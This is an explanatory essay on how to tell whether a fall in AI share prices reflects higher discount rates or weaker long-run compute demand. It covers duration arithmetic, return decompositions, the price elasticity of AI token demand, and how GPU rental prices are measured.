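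If nothing about the firm has changed and the 30% fall is a mistake, the buyer's return roughly shows how big the mistake is. Someone who buys at $3,385 million earns 57% if the price corrects itself within a year, and about 18% a year if that takes five years. Blaming the whole fall on impatient sellers implies that such returns were available, though limits to arbitrage can keep them available for a while.

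The 1% figure assumes that cash returns to its old path. If the halving is permanent, the firm loses half its value, and investors who think about three-fifths of the halving will last can justify a 30% fall. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the small advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026), includes a calculation that depends heavily on whether a shortfall lasts. It estimates that a buyer of Anthropic at $2 trillion, the price then reported, would earn 2.2–4.5% a year over ten years if next year's revenue is about $82 billion, and 11.4–13.9% if it is about $193 billion. Both cases then assume the same growth rate, so a weak year is never made up. That may be reasonable for a company with only a few quarters of large revenue, but the lower return comes from revenue staying lower in later years, and the weak year matters only as evidence that it will.

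### Duration

Duration is the average wait for a share's cash, with each year weighted by the present value of the cash that arrives in it. For the invented firm it is 22 years. Dividing by 1.10 gives 20, so small rises in the discount rate lower the firm's value by about 20% per percentage point. A rise of a full point lowers the value by about 17%, because the value becomes less sensitive as the rate rises.

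Ordinary shares have long durations too. A grocer whose annual cash flow of $100 million grows 2% a year forever is worth $1,250 million at a 10% discount rate, with a duration of about 14 years. It loses 11% of its value if the rate rises to 11%. If the rate rises to 12%, the grocer loses 20% and the invented firm loses 30%. If AI shares fall 30% while grocers barely move, a higher discount rate across the whole market can't be the main cause.

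As with cash, how long the change lasts matters more than how big it is at first. If investors want a 15% return for a single year and then go back to 10%, the invented firm loses only about 4% of its value.

Nvidia lost 17% in one day in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said had cost far less to build. Some people called this short-termism. Secfi disagreed in a commentary that week, arguing that because investors were paying about 50 times Nvidia's yearly profit, a small cut to the expected size of the chip market should move the price a lot. The arithmetic is right, so the size of a fall alone doesn't show that investors were impatient. But when a price depends heavily on distant profits, mistakes about those profits move it a lot, so an overreaction would also produce a large fall.

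### The same sum for real companies

Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, runs the calculation in terms of revenue, because accounting choices affect revenue less than profit. The method is in his slides of late 2025, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*. For a firm that has finished growing quickly, it amounts to

V = R(1 + g) × m × (1 − g/ROE)/(r − g)

where R is this year's revenue, m the share of it that becomes net profit, g the final growth rate and r the discount rate. ROE is return on equity, the profit per dollar of owners' capital, and g/ROE is the share of profit that the firm must reinvest to keep growing. Damodaran put in Nvidia's value of $5 trillion, a 9% discount rate, 4% growth, a 53% margin and a 64% return on equity, and got a break-even revenue of $483 billion. If Nvidia needs five years to reach that state and pays its owners 2% a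 year meanwhile, its value has to grow by the other 7% a year, which raises the figure to $678 billion.

By 20 November 2026 Nvidia was worth $3.52 trillion, according to 金融界's *市值崩了2万亿，英伟达(NVDA.US)到底了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on Damodaran's views. With Damodaran's other inputs unchanged, the break-even revenue for that value is about $340 billion. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, is $463 billion. The price therefore made sense if revenue was about to fall by about 27% and then grow slowly, but it made equal sense if revenue held and the margin fell from 53% to about 39%. In the second case, the world could be using as much compute as anyone had forecast while paying less for the chips.

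When Jensen Huang left Nvidia, analysts disagreed about how much lasting damage his departure would do. Damodaran (2026), in *The Cost of Human Frailty*, started from the rule that a change can't affect value unless it affects cash flow or risk. A passing disruption, such as a slow handover or a spell of lower margins, would in most cases reduce Nvidia's value by 5–10%, as 金融界 reported, which is about what the invented firm loses from a one-year delay. Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion, over a third of its value. Damodaran thought the damage would be worse if Nvidia cut back its financing of customers, since that could hurt growth and margins for years. Tully (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s downfall cut Nvidia’s P/E by a third*, argued that Huang's departure could justify the whole loss because he had kept Nvidia's chips from becoming a commodity. The arithmetic supports Tully only in that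 a loss this large requires lasting damage. The board later reinstated Huang, which removed his departure as a reason to expect such damage.

A reverse valuation can also cover the whole industry. 华尔街见闻's *从故事到估值* ("From Story to Valuation") treats the AI businesses of the hyperscalers and the main model developers as one firm, worth $5.5 trillion, that builds, then waits until demand takes off. Each year's delay in the take-off lowers that value by $0.3–0.8 trillion, or roughly 5–15%. Each percentage point of world output that AI revenue finally reaches adds $0.9–4.0 trillion. If chips last a little over three years instead of four, about 70% of the value in the neutral case disappears. This makes compute demand harder to infer from prices, because a fall could reflect worries about how soon chips wear out or become obsolete while customers' demand for computing stays the same.

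Another useful check is to add up the revenue that each company's price requires. Damodaran warns in his slides that every AI company can look plausible alone while their combined break-even revenues exceed any market that could exist. If so, some prices have to fall even if total demand matches forecasts.

Judging whether the required growth is realistic is a separate step, and good analysts have got it badly wrong. The Irish Times (2023) reported that in July 2023 Damodaran valued Nvidia's shares at about $240, when they cost $420, assuming that revenue would grow tenfold with margins near 40%. A month later Fortune (2023) used a reverse valuation by New Constructs to argue that Nvidia was probably substantially overpriced at $1.19 trillion. Nvidia was worth almost three times that after most of November's fall. Both calculations were useful for showing what the price required, but Nvidia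 then did better than either analyst thought likely.

### Telling the causes apart

*Bond yields* show the interest part of the discount rate. For shares with a duration of 22 years, long-term yields are a better guide than the Federal Reserve's short-term rate, which can change without moving them much. If a half-point rise in yields passes fully into the discount rate, it takes 9% off the value of the invented firm, so it can explain less than a third of a 30% fall. The rise often doesn't pass through fully. In *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows*, Damodaran (2026) estimates the return that American share prices imply, given forecasts of company payouts. At the start of October 2026 it was 8.99%, the sum of a 5.29% Treasury yield and a 3.70% premium for risk. Since January the yield had risen by 1.1 points but the implied return by only 0.6, because the premium had shrunk.

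Bond yields also react to the same news as shares. Good news about growth raises expected dividends, which pushes share prices up, but it usually raises expected interest rates too, which pushes them down. *Monetary Uncertainty as a Determinant of the Response of Stock Market* (2022) separates these two effects. If AI shares and bond yields fall on the same day, investors are probably worried about growth or looking for safety. If shares fall while yields rise, higher interest rates are a more likely explanation, which is how Croucher explained the November sell-off.

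*Credit spreads* are the extra yield that a company's bonds pay over government bonds of the same maturity. They cover expected losses from default and a premium for bearing that risk. If spreads widen for all companies, lenders want more reward for risk. But if they widen for data-centre operators and hold steady for other borrowers with the same credit rating, lenders have doubts about the rent those operators will collect. A bond that matures in 2031 helps here because its owner needs the operator's customers to keep paying until then.

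Long-duration shares outside AI, whose value depends mainly on cash expected far in the future, make a natural comparison group. Biotechnology companies with no drug on sale yet are one example, and demand for computing hardly affects them. Their shares should fall with AI shares if the discount rate rose, and fall less if investors cut their forecasts for AI. This test can fail when investors who are forced to sell own both groups.

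*Option prices* show how much investors will pay for protection. Ian Martin's 2017 paper *What Is the Expected Return on the Market?* shows how to use index option prices to calculate a minimum for the expected return on shares above the interest rate. This minimum is roughly the square of the volatility that the options imply, so a rise in yearly volatility from 20% to 30% lifts it from about 4% to about 9%. Most options expire within a year or two, though, and a premium that is five points higher for one year takes only about 4% off the value of the invented firm. The options that expire furthest away are the most useful, but few people trade them.

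*Dividend futures* are contracts that pay whatever dividends the companies in an index distribute in a given year, so their prices show whether investors have become gloomier about 2028 or about 2033. The prices also include a premium for risk, so a fall doesn't purely reflect a lower dividend forecast. The bigger problem for AI is that most contracts cover a whole index, in which banks and oil companies pay a large part of the dividends and some AI companies pay little or nothing.

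*Revisions to analysts' long-term forecasts* are the most direct evidence about expected cash, and the reverse valuation shows how large a revision to look for. If analysts cut their forecast of the invented firm's growth up to year 10 from 20% to 18%, its value falls 12%. A 30% fall in value requires a cut to 14.6%. A small cut in forecasts therefore doesn't confirm that lower forecasts caused the fall.

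### What the Campbell–Shiller decomposition found

In 1988 the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller found a way to ask the same question about the whole history of share prices. They approximated a share's return over one period as

r₁ = k + ρ·pd₁ − pd₀ + Δd₁

where pd₀ and pd₁ are the logarithms of the price-dividend ratio at the start and end, Δd₁ is dividend growth, k is a constant and ρ is a number slightly below 1. Moving pd₀ to one side and substituting for pd₁, then for pd₂ and so on, gives

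pd₀ = constant + (Δd₁ − r₁) + ρ(Δd₂ − r₂) + ρ²(Δd₃ − r₃) + …

When a share price is high relative to dividends, fast dividend growth or low returns must follow. Campbell showed that an unexpected return equals the revision to expected dividend growth minus the revision to expected future returns. *Choosing News Topics to Explain Stock Market Returns* (2020) uses his formula to link news coverage to share prices. For a fall in AI shares, the expected future returns in the formula are the discount rate.

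According to *Accounting for News* (2026), news about lasting growth moves the price first and then shows up in dividends as the growth arrives. News about the discount rate never shows up in dividends, and its effect on the price disappears only as later returns make up for it.

Campbell's 1991 paper, *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns*, applied this to American shares from 1927 to 1988. It attributed about a third of the variance of unexpected returns to changing dividend expectations, a third to changing expected returns, and a third to the two moving together. John Cochrane's 2011 lecture, *Discount Rates*, concluded that nearly all the variation in the market's price-dividend ratio corresponds to later returns and almost none to later dividends. Taken at face value, this means that a fall in the whole market is usually weak evidence about future cash flows.

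For a typical single company, by contrast, Tuomo Vuolteenaho's *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?* (2002) found that the variance of cash-flow news is more than twice that of discount-rate news. Changes in the discount rate hit most companies together, while news about one company's cash flow tends to cancel out across a large portfolio. AI shares are between a single company and the whole market, because news about demand for computing affects all of them at once but hardly affects most other companies. The part of a fall that AI shares have in common with the market is therefore more likely to come from discount rates. Any further fall, after allowing for AI shares' longer duration, is more likely to come from changes in cash-flow forecasts.

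Even when a change in interest rates sets off a move in share prices, the rate itself may explain little of it. *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026) breaks down how American shares respond to a monetary policy surprise. News about the risk premium accounts for 59% of the response, dividends for 33% and the real interest rate for 8%. The 90% range for the risk premium's share runs from 19% to 108%, so this ranking is quite uncertain.

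Later work has challenged both the method and how its results are interpreted. Long Chen and Xinlei Zhao's *Return Decomposition* (2009) points out that researchers usually estimate the discount-rate part and call the remainder cash-flow news, so any error in the first estimate ends up in the second. When Chen and Zhao applied the method to Treasury bonds, whose payments are fixed, it produced a large amount of "cash-flow news". The formula also assumes that the price-dividend ratio can't grow without limit. *The inverse Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process for parsimonious financial price modeling* (2023) objects that the decomposition fails completely in a bubble where the ratio does grow that way. This is a problem because people want to use the decomposition when they suspect a bubble.

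The more important challenge comes from surveys of what people expected. In their 2021 paper *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, Ricardo De la O and Sean Myers found that expected cash flow growth explains most of the movement in the S&P 500's price ratios, while expected returns barely changed. Both this and Cochrane's result can be true. When investors become too optimistic, as Bordalo and colleagues found they do, later returns are low, and the decomposition counts this as a low discount rate even though investors never agreed to accept low returns. So when historical studies attribute a price movement to discount rates, some of it probably comes from mistaken forecasts, and a fall in AI shares may well reflect changed beliefs about the long run, even if those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

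### Mistakes in running the sum backwards

The final growth rate is the easiest input to abuse. Cutting it from 4% to 3% lowers the invented firm's value by 11%, without any news about the next ten years. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, suggests that a perpetual growth rate of 3% or 3.5% probably makes the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation. That overstates the effect for most companies. The same half point changes the invented firm's value by less than 6%, and a gap as wide as Phalippou's needs a discount rate of around 4.5%. But the effect does grow quickly as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. Anyone comparing a price before and after a fall should use the same final growth rate in both calculations, unless there is a specific reason to think the outlook for the 2040s has changed. The rate also can't exceed the growth rate of the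 economy, or the firm would eventually become larger than the economy.

A subtler error occurs when analysts' forecasts lag behind prices. Suppose investors have correctly concluded that the invented firm's fast growth will end after year 5, but published forecasts still show it continuing to year 10. An analyst who puts the new price and the old forecasts into the formula gets a discount rate of 13.4% and reports that investors have become much more nervous, when they have only lowered their forecasts of the firm's cash.

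In November, Nvidia's shares traded at 15 times the last four quarters' earnings and 8.2 times forecast earnings, according to Phillips (2026), *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*. Analysts therefore still expected earnings to rise by more than 80%. But if investors wanted a return of 10% a year and the shares traded at 20 times earnings in 2031, as Phillips assumed, profit had to grow by only 7.9% in total over five years. Without dividends and share buybacks, the required growth is about 20%, which is still under 4% a year. Either the shares were very cheap or the forecasts were out of date, and the ratio of 8.2 doesn't show which.

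Valuations of young companies vary even more. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports New Constructs' scenarios, which value Anthropic at $144 billion if revenue grows 20% a year from 2028, $1.1 trillion at 36% and $2 trillion at 56%. The scenarios also assume different margins, which rise to 20% in the lowest valuation and are 10% immediately in the highest. A 30% fall in the price therefore corresponds to a revision far smaller than the range of forecasts.

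Analysts also go wrong when they apply one discount rate to very different firms. *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) separates suppliers such as Nvidia, builders such as the hyperscalers, and firms that sell AI products, whose risks differ as much as the timing of their cash flows. The slides use a rate of 9% for Nvidia, when the average American company was at about 8%. *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) notes that Anthropic, which has large compute commitments, has a credit rating of BB+, just below investment grade. If a firm like that had the same expected cash flows as the invented firm, and investors discounted them at 14%, it would be worth $2,565 million. An analyst who assumed 10% would wrongly conclude from that price that investors expect fast growth to end in a little over four years.

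Debt widens the gap further. If the invented firm owes $2,000 million, its shares are worth $2,835 million, and a one-point rise in the discount rate cuts the value of the firm by 17% but the value of its shares by 29%. Shares in a neocloud that borrowed to buy its chips can therefore fall much further than those of a debt-free company, even if the forecast of compute demand is the same for both and hasn't changed.

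## What a lasting change in compute demand would consist of

Under explanation B, something is holding long-run compute use below what people expected. Models could become so efficient that customers need less compute even though they use AI more. Customers could decline to pay what the computing costs. Power shortages, local votes or an agreement to slow the most advanced models could also stop companies from building. People often mistake a shift to a different kind of chip for lower demand, because it can shrink one chip company's sales while total compute grows.

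Any of these can cause a delay, in which customers do the same computing later, or a permanent loss, in which they never do it. Usage figures look the same in both cases for the first few years. If compute use would have grown 40% a year and everything starts a year late, use next year is 29% below the old forecast, and the gap stays at 29% until growth slows and delayed use catches up. A one-year delay reduced the invented firm's value by only 9%, so an investor who mistakes a delay for a permanent loss will sell far too cheaply.

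### When efficiency reduces total compute

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. Commentators now often cite this Jevons paradox when AI gets cheaper. Whether the paradox holds depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%.

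Suppose a better model cuts the compute that each task needs by a factor of k, and sellers cut the price of a task by the same factor. With an elasticity of ε, customers buy k^ε times as many tasks, and each task uses 1/k as much compute. So

new compute ÷ old compute = k^ε × 1/k = k^(ε − 1)

Total compute rises if ε is above 1 and falls if ε is below 1. Customers' total spending changes by the same factor, because they buy k^ε times as many tasks at 1/k of the price.

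In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, an elasticity of 0.8 would leave the world using about 0.6 times as much compute after one year, and an elasticity of 1.2 about 1.7 times as much. After three years, the figures would be 0.2 and 4.7. A difference in elasticity that most economists would call small therefore determines whether efficiency gains reduce or increase demand for compute.

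The rule works only if sellers pass on the whole saving. If compute per task falls 13-fold but the price falls only fivefold, total compute drops by almost half even at an elasticity of 1.2. A price cut that comes out of the seller's profit margin saves no compute, so every extra task adds to the total. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of cut a seller has made. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Willison (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that another of its models had found ways to make the computation more efficient, which would be a real saving. But Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that at its old price Luna would have offered less quality for the money than a Chinese rival, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

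### What the 13-fold figure measures

Roodman and Bye found the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. In January 2025 a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. These are prices for a fixed score, not the average price customers pay, because customers don't keep buying the same score. The price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can briefly charge a premium for anything new. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit rather than a reduction in the compute used.

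Customers tend to move up to better models. Sellers bill by the token, a fragment of text that a model processes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price that developers paid per token stayed roughly constant through 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices for the same models fell about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices fell about 52% a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased token use faster than token prices fell. With Zhu's quality-adjusted figure, k is only about 2, and an elasticity of 0.8 would lower compute by 14% instead of 40%.

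Better hardware accounts for some of the 13-fold fall in price, and it makes each unit of compute cheaper without reducing the number of units a task needs. Roodman and Bye say AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as compute. They must be comparing logarithmic rates, since they also put AI 54 times ahead of electricity, so compute gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.5 a year. That leaves a factor of about 8.5 for everything else. If ε is the elasticity of demand, total compute then changes by a factor of 13^ε/8.5, which is 0.9 at an elasticity of 0.8 and 2.6 at 1.2. The break-even elasticity drops from 1 to about 0.83. At elasticities between 0.83 and 1, customers would use more compute each year but spend less on it, which would hurt chip companies' sales.

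### Estimates of the elasticity

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, compared models with one another and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05–0.07. This almost certainly understates the effect of price, because better models both cost more and attract more customers.

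Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.55 from a similar comparison. They then compared companies that sell the same open model, to hold quality equal, and got 1.08 and 1.11. This second comparison has the opposite fault. It overstates how much total demand responds to price, because a customer who switches to a cheaper seller adds no computing to the world's total. They conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially below 1 in the short run. They leave the long run open, because firms take time to work out what to use AI for.

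A discount in summer 2026 came closer to an experiment. With OpenAI's own price cuts included, two of its models, Terra and Luna, became 60% and 90% cheaper on OpenRouter, and their daily use rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold. Use of a third model, still at full price, rose only 1.1-fold. Those increases imply elasticities of 1.9 and 1.1, though Terra and Luna had been available for less than three weeks and would have gained customers anyway. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from rival companies, but this doesn't show whether customers switched or the extra use was new, because shares always add up to 100%. Terra and Luna's combined share rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, which would also have happened if their tokens had risen 12-fold and use of all other models had stayed the same.

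The newest figures cover the whole OpenRouter marketplace. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid token use rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price per token fell 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). OpenRouter's own elasticity measure dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, tokens rose 39% and spending stayed flat, which implies an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of zero, spending would have fallen 28%. These figures contradict the claim in Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) that the drop means elasticity is falling ever closer to zero.

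Kedrosky is right to distrust the paradox, but not for the reason he gives. A measure like this attributes all the growth in use to cheaper tokens, including growth that would have happened at constant prices. Agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one job, went from 19% of OpenRouter's tokens to 79% in under a year, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), and much of that increase came from better models. Taken at face value, the January-to-November figures imply an elasticity of about 2.1. The elasticity was about 1.2 if use would have grown fivefold without any price cut, or about 0.8 if it would have grown tenfold, and nobody knows which is closer.

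The 44-fold rise in tokens probably came with a much smaller rise in compute. Agents reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times, and a model can reread stored text without repeating most of the calculation.

Efficiency gains can also reduce compute use temporarily, because the savings come at once while new uses take years to develop. As an invented example, suppose compute per task falls fourfold and the elasticity of demand is 0.7 in the first year and 1.3 in the long run. Compute use first falls by about a third, then rises to about one and a half times its old level. The fall is permanent only if the elasticity stays below 1 after firms have had time to adapt, which is most likely when the amount of work is limited, as in translating a fixed stock of documents.

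### DeepSeek and the chip orders that followed

The elasticity question moved markets in January 2025. DeepSeek had published its V3 model the month before, with a technical report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, on 2,048 Nvidia chips slowed down to comply with American export rules. Many headlines didn't mention that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American App Store.

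Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January, wiping out about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss of value any company had suffered. Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips, fell about as much, and the electricity producer Vistra fell 28%. The sellers reasoned that if a small laboratory could match the leaders with a few thousand inferior chips, the hyperscalers were buying far more chips than they would need. That follows only if demand for AI is more or less fixed. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

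R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1. If the whole price gap came from using less compute, and Nvidia's value moved in proportion to long-run compute use, a 17% fall in its shares would imply a demand elasticity of 0.94. An elasticity of 1.06 would imply a rise of about a fifth. The actual compute saving was smaller, because the price gap also included OpenAI's profit margin. Buyers and sellers who agreed on every fact about DeepSeek could still have disagreed on whether Nvidia's shares should rise or fall if their elasticity estimates differed slightly.

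Nvidia regained 9% the next day. Within two weeks Alphabet announced about $75 billion of capital spending for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the year before. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, $57 billion in the quarter that ended that October and $115.8 billion in the latest quarter, almost three times the January figure in under two years. Customers did take up the cheap models. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's tokens reached 20% in mid-2025. Demirer and colleagues found that open models' combined share rose from about 25% to 45% by August, then fell back to 25% by December.

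Investors who sold because they expected cheaper AI to shrink chip orders were wrong, at least for the first two years. The episode doesn't show that DeepSeek raised orders, though, because they were already growing fast and nobody can observe what would have happened without R1. It is also weak evidence of how much computing customers ran. On 20 November 2026 Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion, roughly what it had been worth on the Friday before the DeepSeek fall, although its sales had almost tripled. Investors in January 2025 had probably already expected much of that growth.

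### Customers who will not pay enough

Model developers pay for compute partly from sales and partly with investors' money. If customers never pay enough to cover the bill, investors eventually stop making up the difference, and compute use drops to what customers will fund. In a hypothetical case, customers pay for 60% of the computing and the rest stops overnight. If customers' spending then grows 40% a year, total use returns to its old level after about a year and a half. But if the old forecast also assumed growth of 40% a year, use stays 40% below that forecast permanently.

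A fair amount of evidence supports this worry. In October the bank Barclays downgraded Dell, HPE and NetApp, which sell servers and storage to businesses, saying it didn't "see a meaningful AI inflection yet". *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Barclays estimates businesses spend just 5% of their IT budgets on AI, and thinks the three firms' strong sales were due more to expensive memory chips than to AI. Gartner, a research firm, warned the same week that demand from businesses and consumers wasn't supporting the spending on infrastructure.

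Many customers also see no need for the best models. The trading firm Citadel Securities describes users moving to cheaper models wherever the work doesn't require the most advanced ones. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in late 2025, when developers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine marketing and $0.17 for translation. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, notes that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago and that prices have fallen almost as fast. Dubach concludes that cheaper tokens alone won't pay for the data centres.

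Other figures show much stronger growth. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that token use among customers of the payments company Ramp rose 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold, and compares this with the 13.6-fold rise in sales in Anthropic's prospectus. Tunguz is a venture investor with an interest in AI doing well, but the prospectus is a legal document. OpenAI reportedly missed some of its own revenue targets, so spending may be moving between sellers as well as growing. OpenRouter's flat spending is poor evidence about the total because it leaves out subscriptions and everything that customers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

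We can't yet tell from productivity figures whether customers are getting their money's worth from AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, mentions that American productivity grew faster over the summer than economists had expected, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put output per hour up 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI takes up 5% of IT budgets, even a very good return on it would hardly show in productivity for the whole economy.

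That 5% could mean a delay or a permanent loss. Barclays described doubts about timing, and a company that hasn't started using AI may start in 2028. A company that has used it for a year, measured the results and cancelled is much less likely to come back. Renewal rates, and how much customers spend after renewing, would therefore be better evidence of long-run compute use than the share of budgets.

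### Limits on building and on frontier models

Physical limits reduce compute use by restricting supply, which raises the price by an amount that depends on the elasticity of demand. If a power shortage held capacity 30% below what customers would otherwise use, the price would have to rise by about 35% at an elasticity of 1.2, or 56% at 0.8, to bring demand down to capacity. Total rent would fall 6% in the first case and rise 9% in the second. So a shortage is bad for companies that sell new chips but might be good for those that already own some.

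While customers are waiting for chips, efficiency can't reduce compute use either. If a better model halves the compute a task needs, the cloud company gives the freed chips to the next customer in line. Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that in mid-2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called the demand Amazon already had for 2028 "striking". Amazon sells that capacity, so it has reason to talk up demand. But if Jassy is right, the elasticity rule will matter only once supply catches up.

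Construction hadn't stalled by autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A three-year wait for power mostly just delays a project, since its customers will probably still want the computing, though some will have found another way to do the work. In November's midterm elections, voters backed limits on data centres. Such local opposition can either delay computing or prevent it. When one county refuses a data centre, the developer usually tries another, but if most places with spare power refuse, some computing never happens.

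An agreement to limit frontier development, the training of the most capable new models, would directly cut the compute used for training, but developers could use the spare chips to serve customers, so total use might not fall at first. The long-run effect depends on how much of the growth in use comes from better models. Demirer and colleagues found that, with one exception, major model releases in 2025 hardly moved total token use from its trend. But OpenRouter attributes more of the past year's growth to agents than to anything else, and agents became practical only because models improved. These findings are consistent if better models raise use over months rather than in the days after a launch. In that case, a pause of a year or two would delay growth in compute use, while a permanent limit on capability would keep compute use lower than it would otherwise have been.

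### A different kind of chip

Bad news for a chip company can reflect lost market share rather than lower total demand for compute. To use invented figures, if a company's share of new AI chips falls from 80% to 50% while total purchases of new compute grow by half, its sales fall about 6%. Its share price could fall much further, because its customers would have shown that they can do without it.

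This shift has begun. Google's TPU, which it designs with Broadcom, competes with Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and the computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Nvidia's revenue doubled over the past year, so the market has grown fast enough for both until now.

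AI agents are changing the kind of hardware that buyers need. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. A buyer that mostly runs agents may spend more on memory and less on processors, which would hurt Nvidia and help SK Hynix even as customers used more computing than before.

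A buyer that chose TPUs because Nvidia had sold out may come back when supply improves. One that has rewritten its software for TPUs has much less reason to return, and Nvidia would lose those sales for good. Neither decision reduces total compute use. If competition makes chips cheaper, customers will probably use more computing.

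## Measuring demand for compute while prices are falling

Nobody publishes a figure for how much computing AI customers run, so analysts have to infer whether demand has weakened from rents, orders and company accounts. These react at very different speeds. A cloud company can cut the rent it charges within an hour of losing a customer, while a hyperscaler may take a year to change its building plans. In the first weeks after shares fall, only the quick indicators have had time to respond, and many things besides demand can move them.

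### GPU rental prices

The quickest indicator is the hourly price of renting a GPU (graphics processing unit), the chip used for AI. It is the nearest thing to a market price for compute. The chips are mostly Nvidia's H100 and H200 and its newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the rental market by length of contract. Customers can rent on demand or for a few weeks, sign for three months to about three years, or commit to four or five years, which is how AI laboratories reserve tens of thousands of chips at once. Most of the money is in the longer contracts, which buyers and sellers negotiate in private. So there is no public list of prices to average, and each index provider has to decide whose prices to collect.

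Every month SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers about one-year H100 contracts, and checks the answers against real deals, including some it arranges itself. The range between the 25th and 75th percentiles rose from $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.00 to $2.70 in March 2026, and its midpoint rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35. Because the two ranges don't overlap, a few desperate buyers can't account for the rise. The midpoint reached $2.40 in April, still below the $3.05 of early 2023.

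SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite of rental prices. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* limits each provider to one price an hour and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and online marketplaces. The H100 composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October and March, while the one-year contract price rose 38%, probably because cloud companies seldom change their on-demand prices. When demand surges, the chips sell out and the price stays the same until the company raises it in one step. On-demand H100s were sold out from February, so renters could not get one at the listed price. SemiAnalysis considers the share of chips in use a better quick guide to demand for on-demand chips than the price, but cloud companies rarely disclose it.

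The composite rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step, and when a source misses an hour, it carries over that source's last price for a while. These safeguards keep data errors from moving the composite, but they would also delay its response if rents really did collapse in an afternoon. Cruder averages have a worse problem, because they can move when no company has changed its price. If one company charges $2 and another $4, the average is $3, but it jumps to $4 when the cheaper company sells out and leaves the sample.

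### Why the trackers disagree

Published prices for an hour on an Nvidia AI chip have differed by a factor of about eight. SemiAnalysis put the H100 at $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract in October 2025. By the following March, its analysts described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market, where prices change with demand. Both prices can be right because they are for different dates, chips, contract lengths and sellers.

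The choice of chip explains only a small part of the gap. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) cites figures from the index provider Ornn showing that in late April a B200 cost $4.95 an hour, about 1.6 times the $3.15 for an H200. Advertised prices also run above what customers pay. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the median of 36 advertised H100 rates was $3.53, about 1.3 times the $2.74 in a neocloud transaction index. The largest differences come from who is selling and how urgently the customer needs the chip. In early March, Ornn's index had the B200 at $2.31, about a sixth of Amazon's spot price that month.

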